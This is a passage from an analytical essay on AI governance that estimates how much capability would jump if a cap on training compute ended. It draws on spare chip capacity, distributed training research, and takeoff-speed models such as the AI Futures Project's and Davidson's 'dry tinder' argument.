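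Both companies had fast links. Google DeepMind has tried training over slow ones, using a method called Decoupled DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. It continually sends pieces of its copy to a central program, which merges them with pieces from the other sites and sends back the result. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary connections between data centres can provide. In a comparison using Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained with this method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for those trained conventionally.

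*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that resembles training on borrowed inference chips. The team simulated chips that became free for part of each day, as they might when customers sleep. Training of a 2-billion-parameter model started on four groups of chips and at times used up to sixteen. It took 62% of the usual time, about what perfect use of the extra chips would give, and the model was no worse. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 80%. The team also combined two types of TPU in one run without a clear loss of quality.

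But the paper's direct comparisons with ordinary training stop at 9 billion parameters, and frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions. An earlier study of the original DiLoCo found a penalty, which Epoch AI interprets as equivalent to losing a third of the training compute when going from one site to eight. A developer would then need 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Benchmark averages on small models could miss a loss of that size. Even so, a 1.5-fold increase is less than 0.2 OOM, which is small compared with a reserve of one or two OOM.

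Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the largest scheme so far, a hypothetical pretraining run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's, on 23 sites in the eastern United States. The run would take about 100 days, plus at most five more for communication. The builders would first have to connect the sites with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre that has 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. This network would cost $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

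The size of a single run may also be limited. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of the time, a three-month run could not efficiently exceed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP because chips would spend most of the run moving data. The later 23-site design exceeds that figure, partly because of newer evidence that large runs can process more data in each step. A run using the whole fleet of 2025, at 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, would exceed both the estimated limit and the 23-site design.

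### How long conversion would take

There seem to be no published figures on how much of the fleet its owners could free for training within a given time. The estimates below are judgements unless a source is named.

The chips that a developer already uses for experiments are the easiest to redirect. They run training software, they usually have good networks, and no customer depends on them. Moving them to one large run might take days or weeks. Chips that serve the developer's own customers can be switched nearly as quickly, but the developer would lose revenue. If OpenAI moved half its inference chips to training for three and a half months and revenue fell in proportion, it would lose nearly $6 billion at its August 2026 revenue rate, as well as any customers who didn't come back.

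Chips that other companies rent would take longer to reclaim. A cloud provider would have to wait for contracts to end, buy customers out or break its agreements. Many of those customers are competing AI developers with their own plans for the hardware. A government could order the transfer in an emergency, but for a commercial developer, getting the chips back could easily take a year.

Adapting the network for training can take anywhere from no time to more than a year. A data centre built for training needs no network changes. One built only for serving may have fast links within each rack but slower ones between racks, because a copy of the model fits on relatively few chips. Upgrading that network requires buying switches and cable and interrupting service. New long-distance fibre also needs permits, which makes training methods that tolerate slow links especially important.

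Training software has to suit the hardware's layout. In Meta's tests with very limited links between clusters, pipeline parallelism trained a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of itself for each token) 49% faster than data parallelism did. With a conventional 17-billion-parameter model, data parallelism was 28% faster. An optimiser that searched for better settings made training up to 65% faster than Meta's production configuration did. A team working with an unfamiliar mixture of buildings could therefore waste a good part of its chips' capacity at first.

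Breakdowns also become a bigger problem as clusters grow. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With conventional training that could drop failed hardware and continue, the cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work. Dividing it into eight independent groups raised this to 88%.

The run itself takes about three and a half months on the assumptions used for the fleet estimates, and further training and testing might add one or two months. A developer using mostly its own chips might therefore have a much better model five to eight months after deciding to build it. If it had to rent chips and build new networks, a year or more seems more likely. A company that knew when a cap would end could shorten either timeline by tuning its software and scheduling its contracts in advance.

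### From the theoretical reserve to a usable one

A simple discount multiplies the share of chips suitable for pretraining by the share of those that owners release in time, then divides by the extra compute needed to split the run across sites. If half the fleet is suitable and owners release half of that within six months, a quarter remains. Dividing by Epoch AI's 1.5-fold penalty for eight sites reduces this to a sixth. Both of the one-half shares are illustrative.

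| Chips available at the end of 2025 | Whole fleet, relative to Grok 4's run | OpenAI alone, relative to Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 230× | 25× |
| Half suitable | 115× | 12× |
| Half of those released | 58× | 6× |
| After the eight-site penalty | 38× | 4× |

The discount is about sixfold, or 0.8 OOM. It reduces the fleet's theoretical gap from 2.4 OOM to 1.6, and OpenAI's from 1.4 to 0.6. The discount would have to be 230-fold to remove the fleet's gap, far more than any of the engineering evidence suggests. The whole-fleet column still applies only if competing owners cooperate, so the single-developer column is the better guide to what could happen soon after a cap ended.

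For OpenAI, the fractions are probably too pessimistic. Nearly all its chips in 2025 were Nvidia GPUs that could train models, and about half its compute already went to research. That half alone would support a run about 12 times the size of Grok 4's, or eight times after the penalty, without displacing any customers. A run with a large share of reinforcement learning could also use inference-only chips.

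If only a sixth of the fleet is usable for training both now and in five years, the reserve is smaller, but it still grows tenfold when the gap does. Its growth slows only if the usable share falls. That could happen as companies buy more specialised chips, and a cap on training would give them another reason to buy those. If inference-only designs went from almost none of the fleet to half of it in five years, the reserve for pretraining would grow fivefold instead of tenfold.

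## How much capability a larger training run would add

After the cap ended, a single developer with OpenAI's chips could probably make a training run several times larger than any before it, even allowing for unsuitable hardware and slow network links. Ten times the compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable in any obvious sense, so a useful measure of the gain is how many months or years of ordinary progress the larger run would deliver at once.

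### Resuming or catching up

One formula covers both of Stein-Perlman's models, in which progress either resumes at its old pace after a restriction or catches up to where it would have been. Suppose a cap slows AI progress to a fraction u of its usual pace, which leaves developers (1 − u)T years behind after T years. If f is the fraction of that shortfall they recover once they finish a run of the size they would otherwise have reached, then

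jump = f × (1 − u) × T

A five-year cap that held progress to 80% of its usual pace would leave developers a year behind where they would otherwise have been. Lifting the cap would produce no jump in the resume model (f = 0) and a jump of one year's progress in the catch-up model (f = 1).

Stein-Perlman pointed out in his post for AI Impacts that the fraction of delayed progress recovered after a pause also determines how much of its lead a company loses by slowing down voluntarily. A leading developer that pauses for a year loses a year of its lead if progress only resumes at its earlier pace, but regains most of that year if progress catches up to the earlier trend. People who consider the overhang very dangerous should therefore also think that the leader would lose little by pausing, though they rarely argue this.

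### What developers learn from smaller runs

Much of the research behind today's models went into making larger runs work at all. The catch-up model leaves out this work and treats a large run as something a developer can simply buy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models of up to 10^19 FLOP using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At that size, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn against concluding that design hardly mattered, because as models and clusters grow, the signals that guide training can explode or fade to nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes impossibly slow. Many of the important design changes removed such obstacles, a benefit that doesn't show up in tests on small models.

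Under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, developers would still meet these obstacles, but while increasing training compute by at most 58% a year. A tenfold jump would cover five years of that growth at once, skipping the intermediate steps. Some of the problems would be familiar from smaller runs, and some would be new.

The data has to suit the larger model too. A training run ten times larger usually needs about three times as much text. Small models gain a lot from strict filtering because they have little capacity to waste. Patel and Han suspect that large models do better with a bigger, less filtered collection than with many passes over a clean one. If so, a data mixture tuned for capped models could be wrong for their successor. They did not investigate whether synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, can supply the extra text.

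How much a larger training run would add also depends on the tasks available for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149 on AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the essay in which Anthropic released the data, reports that GPT-4o had almost the same pretraining loss as o3 and scored 127. So better pretraining was worth about 10 points and heavy reinforcement learning about 22. A developer that used its whole compute reserve for pretraining would miss much of the benefit. Reinforcement learning also takes work to prepare, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for it.

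A large jump is still possible, because developers who expected a cap to end could prepare by collecting data, writing harder tasks, and studying small models for signs of problems that might appear at larger sizes. Nobody has run the experiment, but in our judgement f is probably well above zero and somewhat below one under a growth cap.

### Time horizons and compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most explicit model of how slower compute growth affects capabilities. It expresses capability as a time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

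The model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, algorithms improve faster with more compute for experiments, E, while the parameter β allows for good ideas getting harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments and training keep constant shares of R&D compute. They also observe that the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute have each grown at a steady rate. Together these imply that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

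The second equation has no term for researchers. In this model, a shortage of researchers, human or artificial, never holds back progress, so AI systems can't start a takeoff by doing research on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this exclusion and say their forecasts hold only until such a takeoff begins, if one does. In a version of the model that includes human staff, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

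One projection uses OpenAI's reported spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A model with a one-month time horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

These dates are outdated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Reaching a working month, about 170 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. At the old pace that would take two years, which puts a one-month horizon in 2028 even without the acceleration of recent years. METR described 16 hours as near the upper limit of what it could measure without new tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)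 add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The four-year delay also shrinks, because models that start further ahead cover more of the distance before compute growth slows. The rule that horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth does carry over to a cap.

To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so a run with ten times the compute and unchanged algorithms would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. The fit is good, but it is based on only two families of fairly old models, and the team estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The line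 also flattens slightly at the top, and if the flattening is real, a very large run would add less than the formula predicts.

The model can also be applied to a growth cap, which its creators did not consider. In OpenAI's history, horizon and R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate, so the exponents for training and experiment compute should sum to about 1. The training exponent is 0.454, which leaves 0.546 for experiments. If both kinds of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as the chip fleet does, the horizon would also grow 2.5-fold a year. If training compute were capped at 1.58-fold growth and experiment compute were not capped, the horizon would still grow about twofold a year. After five years, the horizon would be 2.8 times shorter than without the cap, and a single training run ten times larger would make up the whole difference.

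This full recovery follows from how Whitfill and colleagues set up the first equation. Capability depends only on current algorithms and compute, so the smaller runs that a developer skipped make no difference. This is the catch-up model with f equal to 1, and it is best read as an upper limit on the jump from a given run. It still shows why a cap on training alone is easier to reverse than a general slowdown. Experiments continue under the cap, and the algorithms they produce are available when it ends.

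### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

A more general approach is to estimate how much of overall progress comes from larger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score on the benchmark. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

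Then they separated the sources of the improvement with the equation

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b the quality of the algorithms. Three generations of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Algorithms therefore supplied about 54% of the yearly gain and compute the other 46%. Expressed as efficiency, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold a year.

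An even split is thus a reasonable central estimate, but the uncertainty is wide. The yearly gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, which would put compute's share of the total anywhere from four-fifths down to a tenth. The high end comes largely from the Llama 3.1 models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why those models' k was so low. Whitfill and colleagues' method gives algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, compute's share is 55%. Both estimates rely on Llama 3.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

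### From multiples to years

Let R be the factor by which the run grows when the cap ends, g the usual yearly growth factor of training compute, and s the share of progress that comes from compute. With full catch-up, the larger run is worth

years of progress = s × ln R / ln g

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a range of four to five for g. The table uses 4.5 and applies the formula to the fivefold, tenfold and 32-fold increases in the unused reserve after five years. Its last two columns instead come from statistical estimates by Ho and colleagues and by Whitfill and colleagues, with the horizon doubling every seven months.

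| Larger run | Years of training-compute growth | Years of progress if s is 0.5 | Years on Ho and colleagues' scale | Longer time horizon, and years that would normally take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1× (0.6) |
| 10× | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.8× (0.9) |
| 32× | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.8× (1.3) |

The multiples in the first column show how much the reserve grows, on top of any gap that existed when the cap began. The separate comparison with a world without a cap gave a 12- to 40-fold jump after five years, worth 0.8 to 1.2 years of capability progress. OpenAI's discounted reserve at the end of 2025, four to eight times Grok 4's run, would be worth about six to eight months.

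A year of progress would arrive quickly, though it is hardly a leap to superintelligence by itself. If a developer spent six months on a 32-fold larger run, it would gain 1.2 years of progress on top of the ordinary half-year, so AI would advance at more than three times its usual pace during those months. With a tenfold larger run, it would advance at about two and a half times its usual pace.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold larger run was equivalent to 1.1 years of progress at the slower pace and is equivalent to less than seven months at the faster one. The run adds the same capability in both cases, but ordinary progress would now provide it sooner.

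Anthropic's Mythos Preview offers a rough check on the table's estimate that five times the compute puts a model six months ahead. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessors, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd infers from this that it is about five times larger. Training a model that much larger could easily take more than five times the compute. By Anthropic's account, Mythos scored 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year on AECI, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released later, was back near the old trend. This pattern fits a one-off gain from size better than a general acceleration of research, although Todd also considers other explanations and one model is weak evidence.

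### If algorithms dominate

Much of the newest evidence suggests that compute accounts for less than half of capability growth. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Estimates for GPT-4 run from about 2.1 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so training compute rose less than fivefold between GPT-4 and those models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a fivefold increase is worth about 0.27 units, while the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone is 1.05. Larger runs would then explain at most about a quarter of the improvement.

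Other estimates put compute's share of progress between a fifth and a half. The forum post that credits algorithms with 60% to 80% of progress leaves 20% to 40% for larger runs and data together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Taken at face value, that would put compute's share at roughly 27% to 35%. But a commenter on the essay's forum version objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Using less compute to match an inefficient model is easier than using less to advance the frontier.

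If compute drives only a fifth of progress (s = 0.2), the low end of these estimates, a fivefold larger run is worth about eleven weeks of progress and a 32-fold larger run about five and a half months. That makes the overhang much less alarming, but it also means the cap would delay progress only a little. Slowing training growth from 4.5-fold to 1.58-fold a year would hold overall progress to about 65% of its usual pace if compute drives half of progress, but to 86% if compute drives a fifth.

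Kaplan's figures may also understate how much large runs matter. His statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more compute. In a thread about the news in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He also thought that a smaller Claude model might have learned partly from a larger one's outputs. If so, counting only the smaller model's own FLOP leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their calculation for this reason, and the 2023 growth-cap proposal tried to account for that compute with its "effective training footprint".

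Chips can matter a great deal even if algorithms play a large role. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. He suggests that a developer could one day stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, 机器之心 reports. A cap that started from the largest run so far, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would not slow such a developer down or leave it with a backlog to release later.

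At the end of 2025, Anthropic had enough chips for a training run 17 times the size of Grok 4's, or at least 85 times the size of the runs behind most of its own 2026 models. No law prevented such a run, but Anthropic evidently had better uses for the hardware, and very large models are expensive to serve. A developer freed from a cap might likewise choose a run well below its maximum, unless it was racing a competitor or wanted one very capable model for its own research.

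### Algorithms that work best at large scale

The calculations so far have treated compute and algorithms as separate, which wouldn't hold if an algorithm's value depends on the size of the run. Ho and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and call this assumption one of the main weaknesses of their estimate.

There is good evidence that some of the most important algorithms depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at MIT, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Changes of optimiser, by contrast, gave about the same advantage at every size. The abstract for the conference version attributes close to 90% of the efficiency gains by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale,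 to innovations whose benefits grow with compute. The team's summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concludes that larger runs may be driving some apparent algorithmic progress.

A cap would then slow progress by more than the even split suggests, because new algorithms would bring smaller gains at the permitted size. The rest of their benefit would stay unused until the cap ended. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. If that advantage grows steadily between the two sizes, it rises about 1.3-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A 32-fold larger run would then perform like one 47 times larger. With three such algorithms,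 it would perform like one about 100 times larger, and the jump in the table would rise from 1.2 years to 1.5.

These algorithms could make the jump larger than the chips alone would allow, so a developer might move slightly ahead of the catch-up path for its training compute. But that gain is available only if the algorithms are found while the cap is in force. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article on research at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A growth cap applies to test runs as well as finished products, so nobody could legally try an idea at a size above the limit. Ideas that show their value only above the limit would have to wait until the cap ended, and would then take months of further work. That would spread the recovery over a longer period, closer to the resume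 model.

Developers could narrow this uncertainty before anyone lifts a cap. They already test methods at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. Davidson wants companies to publish how their latest algorithms perform with both the previous year's compute and the current amount. These results would show how quickly an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, and regulators could use them to estimate how much capability would jump if the cap were lifted.

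## What takeoff models say about extra chips

A larger training run gives progress a single boost, while spare chips used for experiments and automated researchers could speed up progress in every later month. This second effect may be much larger once AI does most AI research. Ten times the compute in a single training run is equivalent to roughly eight to eleven months of ordinary progress. On the estimates below, ten times the compute throughout R&D would shorten a year-long takeoff to about ten weeks.

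In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run AI systems equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that the AI systems match experts at AI research and need about as much compute to run as today's systems.

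Running those copies is inference, so chips built only for serving customers could do it. Many experiments also fit inside one building. Unsuitable chips and slow long-distance links, which shrink the reserve for pretraining about sixfold, therefore matter much less for these uses.

### A model of losing nine-tenths of the chips

The most explicit estimate of how compute affects takeoff speed is for a reduction in compute. In 2026 the AI Futures Project modelled a developer that permanently loses 90% of its R&D compute when it reaches a capability milestone, with equal proportional cuts to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. In the model, the developer takes about six times as long to reach a second milestone as it would if its compute had stayed constant after the first, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

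The calculation treats capability, M, as all the effective training a developer has done so far. Training adds to it at a rate that depends on the speed of the training hardware, T, and the efficiency of the software, S:

dM/dt = T × S

Older takeoff models multiply all the training compute ever spent by today's software efficiency, which makes a sudden cut in compute hard to represent. Dividing the total by ten would erase training already done, even though the developer still has its best model. Leaving the total alone would let each new algorithm improve old training runs, so the cut would look too mild. In the newer model, an algorithm improves only the training that comes after it.

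The pace of progress, v, is the proportional growth of M, or TS/M. It changes over time according to

dv/dt = v × (p − v)

where p is the growth rate of T × S. A tenfold cut in T immediately reduces v tenfold. Software is still improving, though, so p is now larger than v and the pace starts to recover. With hardware fixed, it recovers towards the rate at which software improves, which the AI Futures Project puts at perhaps 1 OOM a year today.

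Software itself gets harder to improve:

growth rate of S = Q / S^β

Here Q is research effort, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The cut also reduces Q, but by less than tenfold, because researchers choose their experiments more carefully when they have fewer chips. The AI Futures Project assumes, based on interviews and surveys of AI researchers, that ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold at today's margin.

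If research effort falls by a factor q, the slowdown N at any given level of capability comes out as

N = (q × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The slowdown is just q when ideas barely get harder to find (β near zero), and it approaches the full tenfold when they get harder very quickly. With q at 2.5, a β of 1.7 gives a slowdown of six. The developer with fewer chips then needs software about 1.7 times as efficient to reach the same capability, and has to find the extra ideas first.

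The AI Futures Project checked the formula against simulations. With its median parameters, the cut slowed progress by a factor of 5.2 to 6, no matter when during the takeoff it came. A cut two years before AI could automate all coding gave a factor of about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody outside the companies knows well. The equations also treat AI development as one endless training run. Developers sometimes start again from scratch, which takes far longer on a tenth of the chips, so a cut might slow them more than the equations predict.

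The underlying model is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Its creators say that only some of the parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. One creator trusts the model less for takeoff speeds than for dates. The sixfold figure is therefore a modelled result that depends a good deal on judgement.

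### More chips instead of fewer

In these equations, an increase in chips speeds up progress by the same factor that a proportional cut slows it down. With ten times the chips, progress would be ten times as fast at first, then settle at about six times its old pace at each level of capability. There are several reasons to doubt that the effects would be this symmetrical in reality.

A developer with a tenth of the chips can still run the same experiments one after another, but one with ten times the chips can't always run next month's experiments today, because it doesn't yet know what they should be. The extra experiments would also tend to be worse, since developers presumably run the most promising ones first. The formula also assumes that a given proportional change in compute always has the same proportional effect on research effort. This is a rough approximation even for a tenfold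 cut, and a riskier one for increases of a hundredfold or more, where data or good ideas might run short instead.

Automation has the opposite effect, because new chips let a fully automated company add researchers as well as experiments, while a company that relies on human researchers can add only experiments. Research effort in the automated company could therefore rise almost in proportion to the number of chips. Sixfold is a reasonable central estimate for a tenfold increase in chips only if these effects roughly cancel out, and no experiment has tested whether they do.

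### Davidson's dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson applies a similar figure to increases. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China that would pause software progress around 2030, just before takeoff, while the world kept building chips. Davidson compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder.

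In Davidson's calculation, the stock of compute under Plan A grows by about 0.7 OOM a year from 2030, then more slowly from 2034. That makes it roughly 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up takeoff about fivefold, so takeoff would be 25 times faster with the 2033 stock and about 600 times faster with the 2040 stock. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

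The same rule applies to smaller reserves. If compute rises by a factor of k, takeoff speeds up by a factor of k^0.7. The table includes the fivefold and 32-fold increases that might be possible after a five-year growth cap. To account for waiting time, the last column assumes that a tenth of the year consists of steps that extra chips can't shorten.

| Increase in compute | Speed-up of takeoff | Length of a takeoff that would have taken a year | Length if a tenth of that year can't be shortened |
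|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 4 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 5× | 10 weeks | 3 months |
| 32× | 11× | 1 month | 2 months |
| 100× | 25× | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 10,000× | about 600× | 14 hours | 5 weeks |

If the interval for cuts also applied to increases, the fivefold reserve would speed up takeoff by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3, and the 32-fold reserve by a factor of 7 to 23.

Davidson's tinder also includes software. Under Plan A, companies publish the algorithms they discover, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips for their own fast takeoff. For these reasons, Davidson leans towards limiting hardware first, though Forethought presents this as an open question.

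### What a training cap would change

Unlike Plan A, a growth cap lets algorithm research continue, so developers would use most new ideas as they discovered them. The software stockpile would consist mainly of methods that help only in training runs above the limit.

Takeoff could also begin before the cap ends, but the cap would free few extra chips for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. Moving all the training chips to experiments would increase experiment compute by a ninth, which would raise research effort by about 4% on the AI Futures Project's figures.

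A cap that held would also limit how much extra compute speeds up takeoff, and the AI Futures Project's equations give a rough estimate of that limit. Suppose experiments and automated researchers get ten times the compute but T stays fixed. With the same illustrative β of 1.7, takeoff is 1.4 times as fast if research effort rises 2.5-fold, and 2.3 times as fast if it rises tenfold. The full five- or sixfold acceleration also requires bigger training runs, which can't happen unless the cap ends or someone breaks it.

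The cap increases the number of chips available at the start of takeoff mainly by delaying takeoff. The size of this effect depends on how much the fleet grows during the delay, which isn't the same as the gap between the fleet and the largest permitted run.

Suppose takeoff would begin in five years without a cap. If compute drives half of progress, the cap would slow progress to 65% of its usual pace and delay takeoff by 2.7 years. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the chip fleet would grow 12-fold during that delay. If the cap then collapsed, takeoff would be five to six times as fast under Davidson's rule. If compute drives only a fifth of progress, the delay is about ten months, the fleet roughly doubles, and takeoff is 1.7 times as fast. If spending on chips levels off after two years, the speed-ups fall to about 2.1 and 1.3 times.

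Even in the worst of these cases, the cap would delay the end of takeoff. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without a cap would start 2.7 years later and last just over two months, so it would end almost two years later. But people would have less time during the takeoff itself, when the most capable systems exist and mistakes are hardest to undo.

### An early model of the trade-off

Maxime Riché tried to model this kind of trade in 2023, in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each of which has a fixed amount of room to grow. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a set level, equivalent to 10^36 FLOP, and its speed depends on how much room each factor has left. Because that level is fixed, developers who have increased one factor less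 by then must have increased another more.

Riché concluded that pausing software research could make the eventual takeoff faster, because software is the largest pool and the quickest to exploit. Heavier early spending on training also made takeoff faster. When developers used up the spending pool three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed rose from 24 to 52 OOM a year. Most of this increase came from larger training clusters, which can run more automated researchers once training ends. Without the extra researchers, the peak speed rose only from 25.5 to 28 OOM a year.

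These numbers have little predictive value. Riché set several parameters arbitrarily, including a hundredfold jump in the rate of improvement when takeoff begins, and warned that the model was not predictive. Riché also modelled the spending overhang as a pool of constant size. Davidson objected that the overhang depends on what fraction of the world's chips the largest run uses, and that the pool doubles every couple of years as chip production grows. Raising training spending quickly gives the pool less time to grow, which is a more careful version of Altman's case for speed.

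### Steps that take time

Extra chips can run more experiments at once, but they can't make a week-long experiment finish in a day, because training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, distinguishes this limit from the need for researchers to coordinate. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they learn.

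The standard growth models include diminishing returns to research, but progress in them can still be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Trammell adds a ceiling on how many can work together productively, which rises as tools for dividing up work improve. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, takeoff still accelerates but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation can raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. A sudden increase in chips would put heavy pressure on this ceiling, because it would enlarge the workforce at once without improving the tools for coordinating it. Automated researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs directly,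 but nobody has yet measured how much easier.

In many takeoff models, capability rises towards infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can't happen if each AI system takes the same time to help produce a better one, however large each improvement is. For capability to rise that way, this time, which Ord calls generation time, must shrink rapidly towards zero. Very fast growth would probably end once it could shrink no further.

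Large training runs are the most obvious delay, and Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. Developers could reduce this delay by training an existing model further or by using more efficient methods that reach the same capability level sooner. More chips can also shorten a run of a given size, until data movement becomes the limit. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds would reduce the delay.

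Serial time is a strong objection to the most extreme version of dry tinder. Compressing a year into 14 hours would mean getting around almost every delay in AI research at once, with no time to check whether the shortcuts worked. If even a tenth of the year is unavoidable, takeoff can be at most ten times as fast, so the 600-fold speed-up falls to about tenfold. The objection matters much less for the smaller reserves that a growth cap might leave. A threefold speed-up falls to 2.5-fold, and an 11-fold one to between five- and sixfold.

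Learning could be another slow step. The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues that AI systems will soon be able to learn almost any skill, but only by slow retraining, which would remove most of the advantage of thinking quickly. A system that learns efficiently might not exist until 2040 or later. On this view, a large fleet of chips doesn't bring takeoff much closer. But the post adds that someone could invent such a system at any time, and that it would then scale up very quickly because the chips would already be there.

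### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Whether takeoff can happen at all on a fixed stock of chips is a separate dispute, and it affects how much the reserve matters. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, sets out the version for AI research, in which compute K and research labour L determine the speed of software progress Y:

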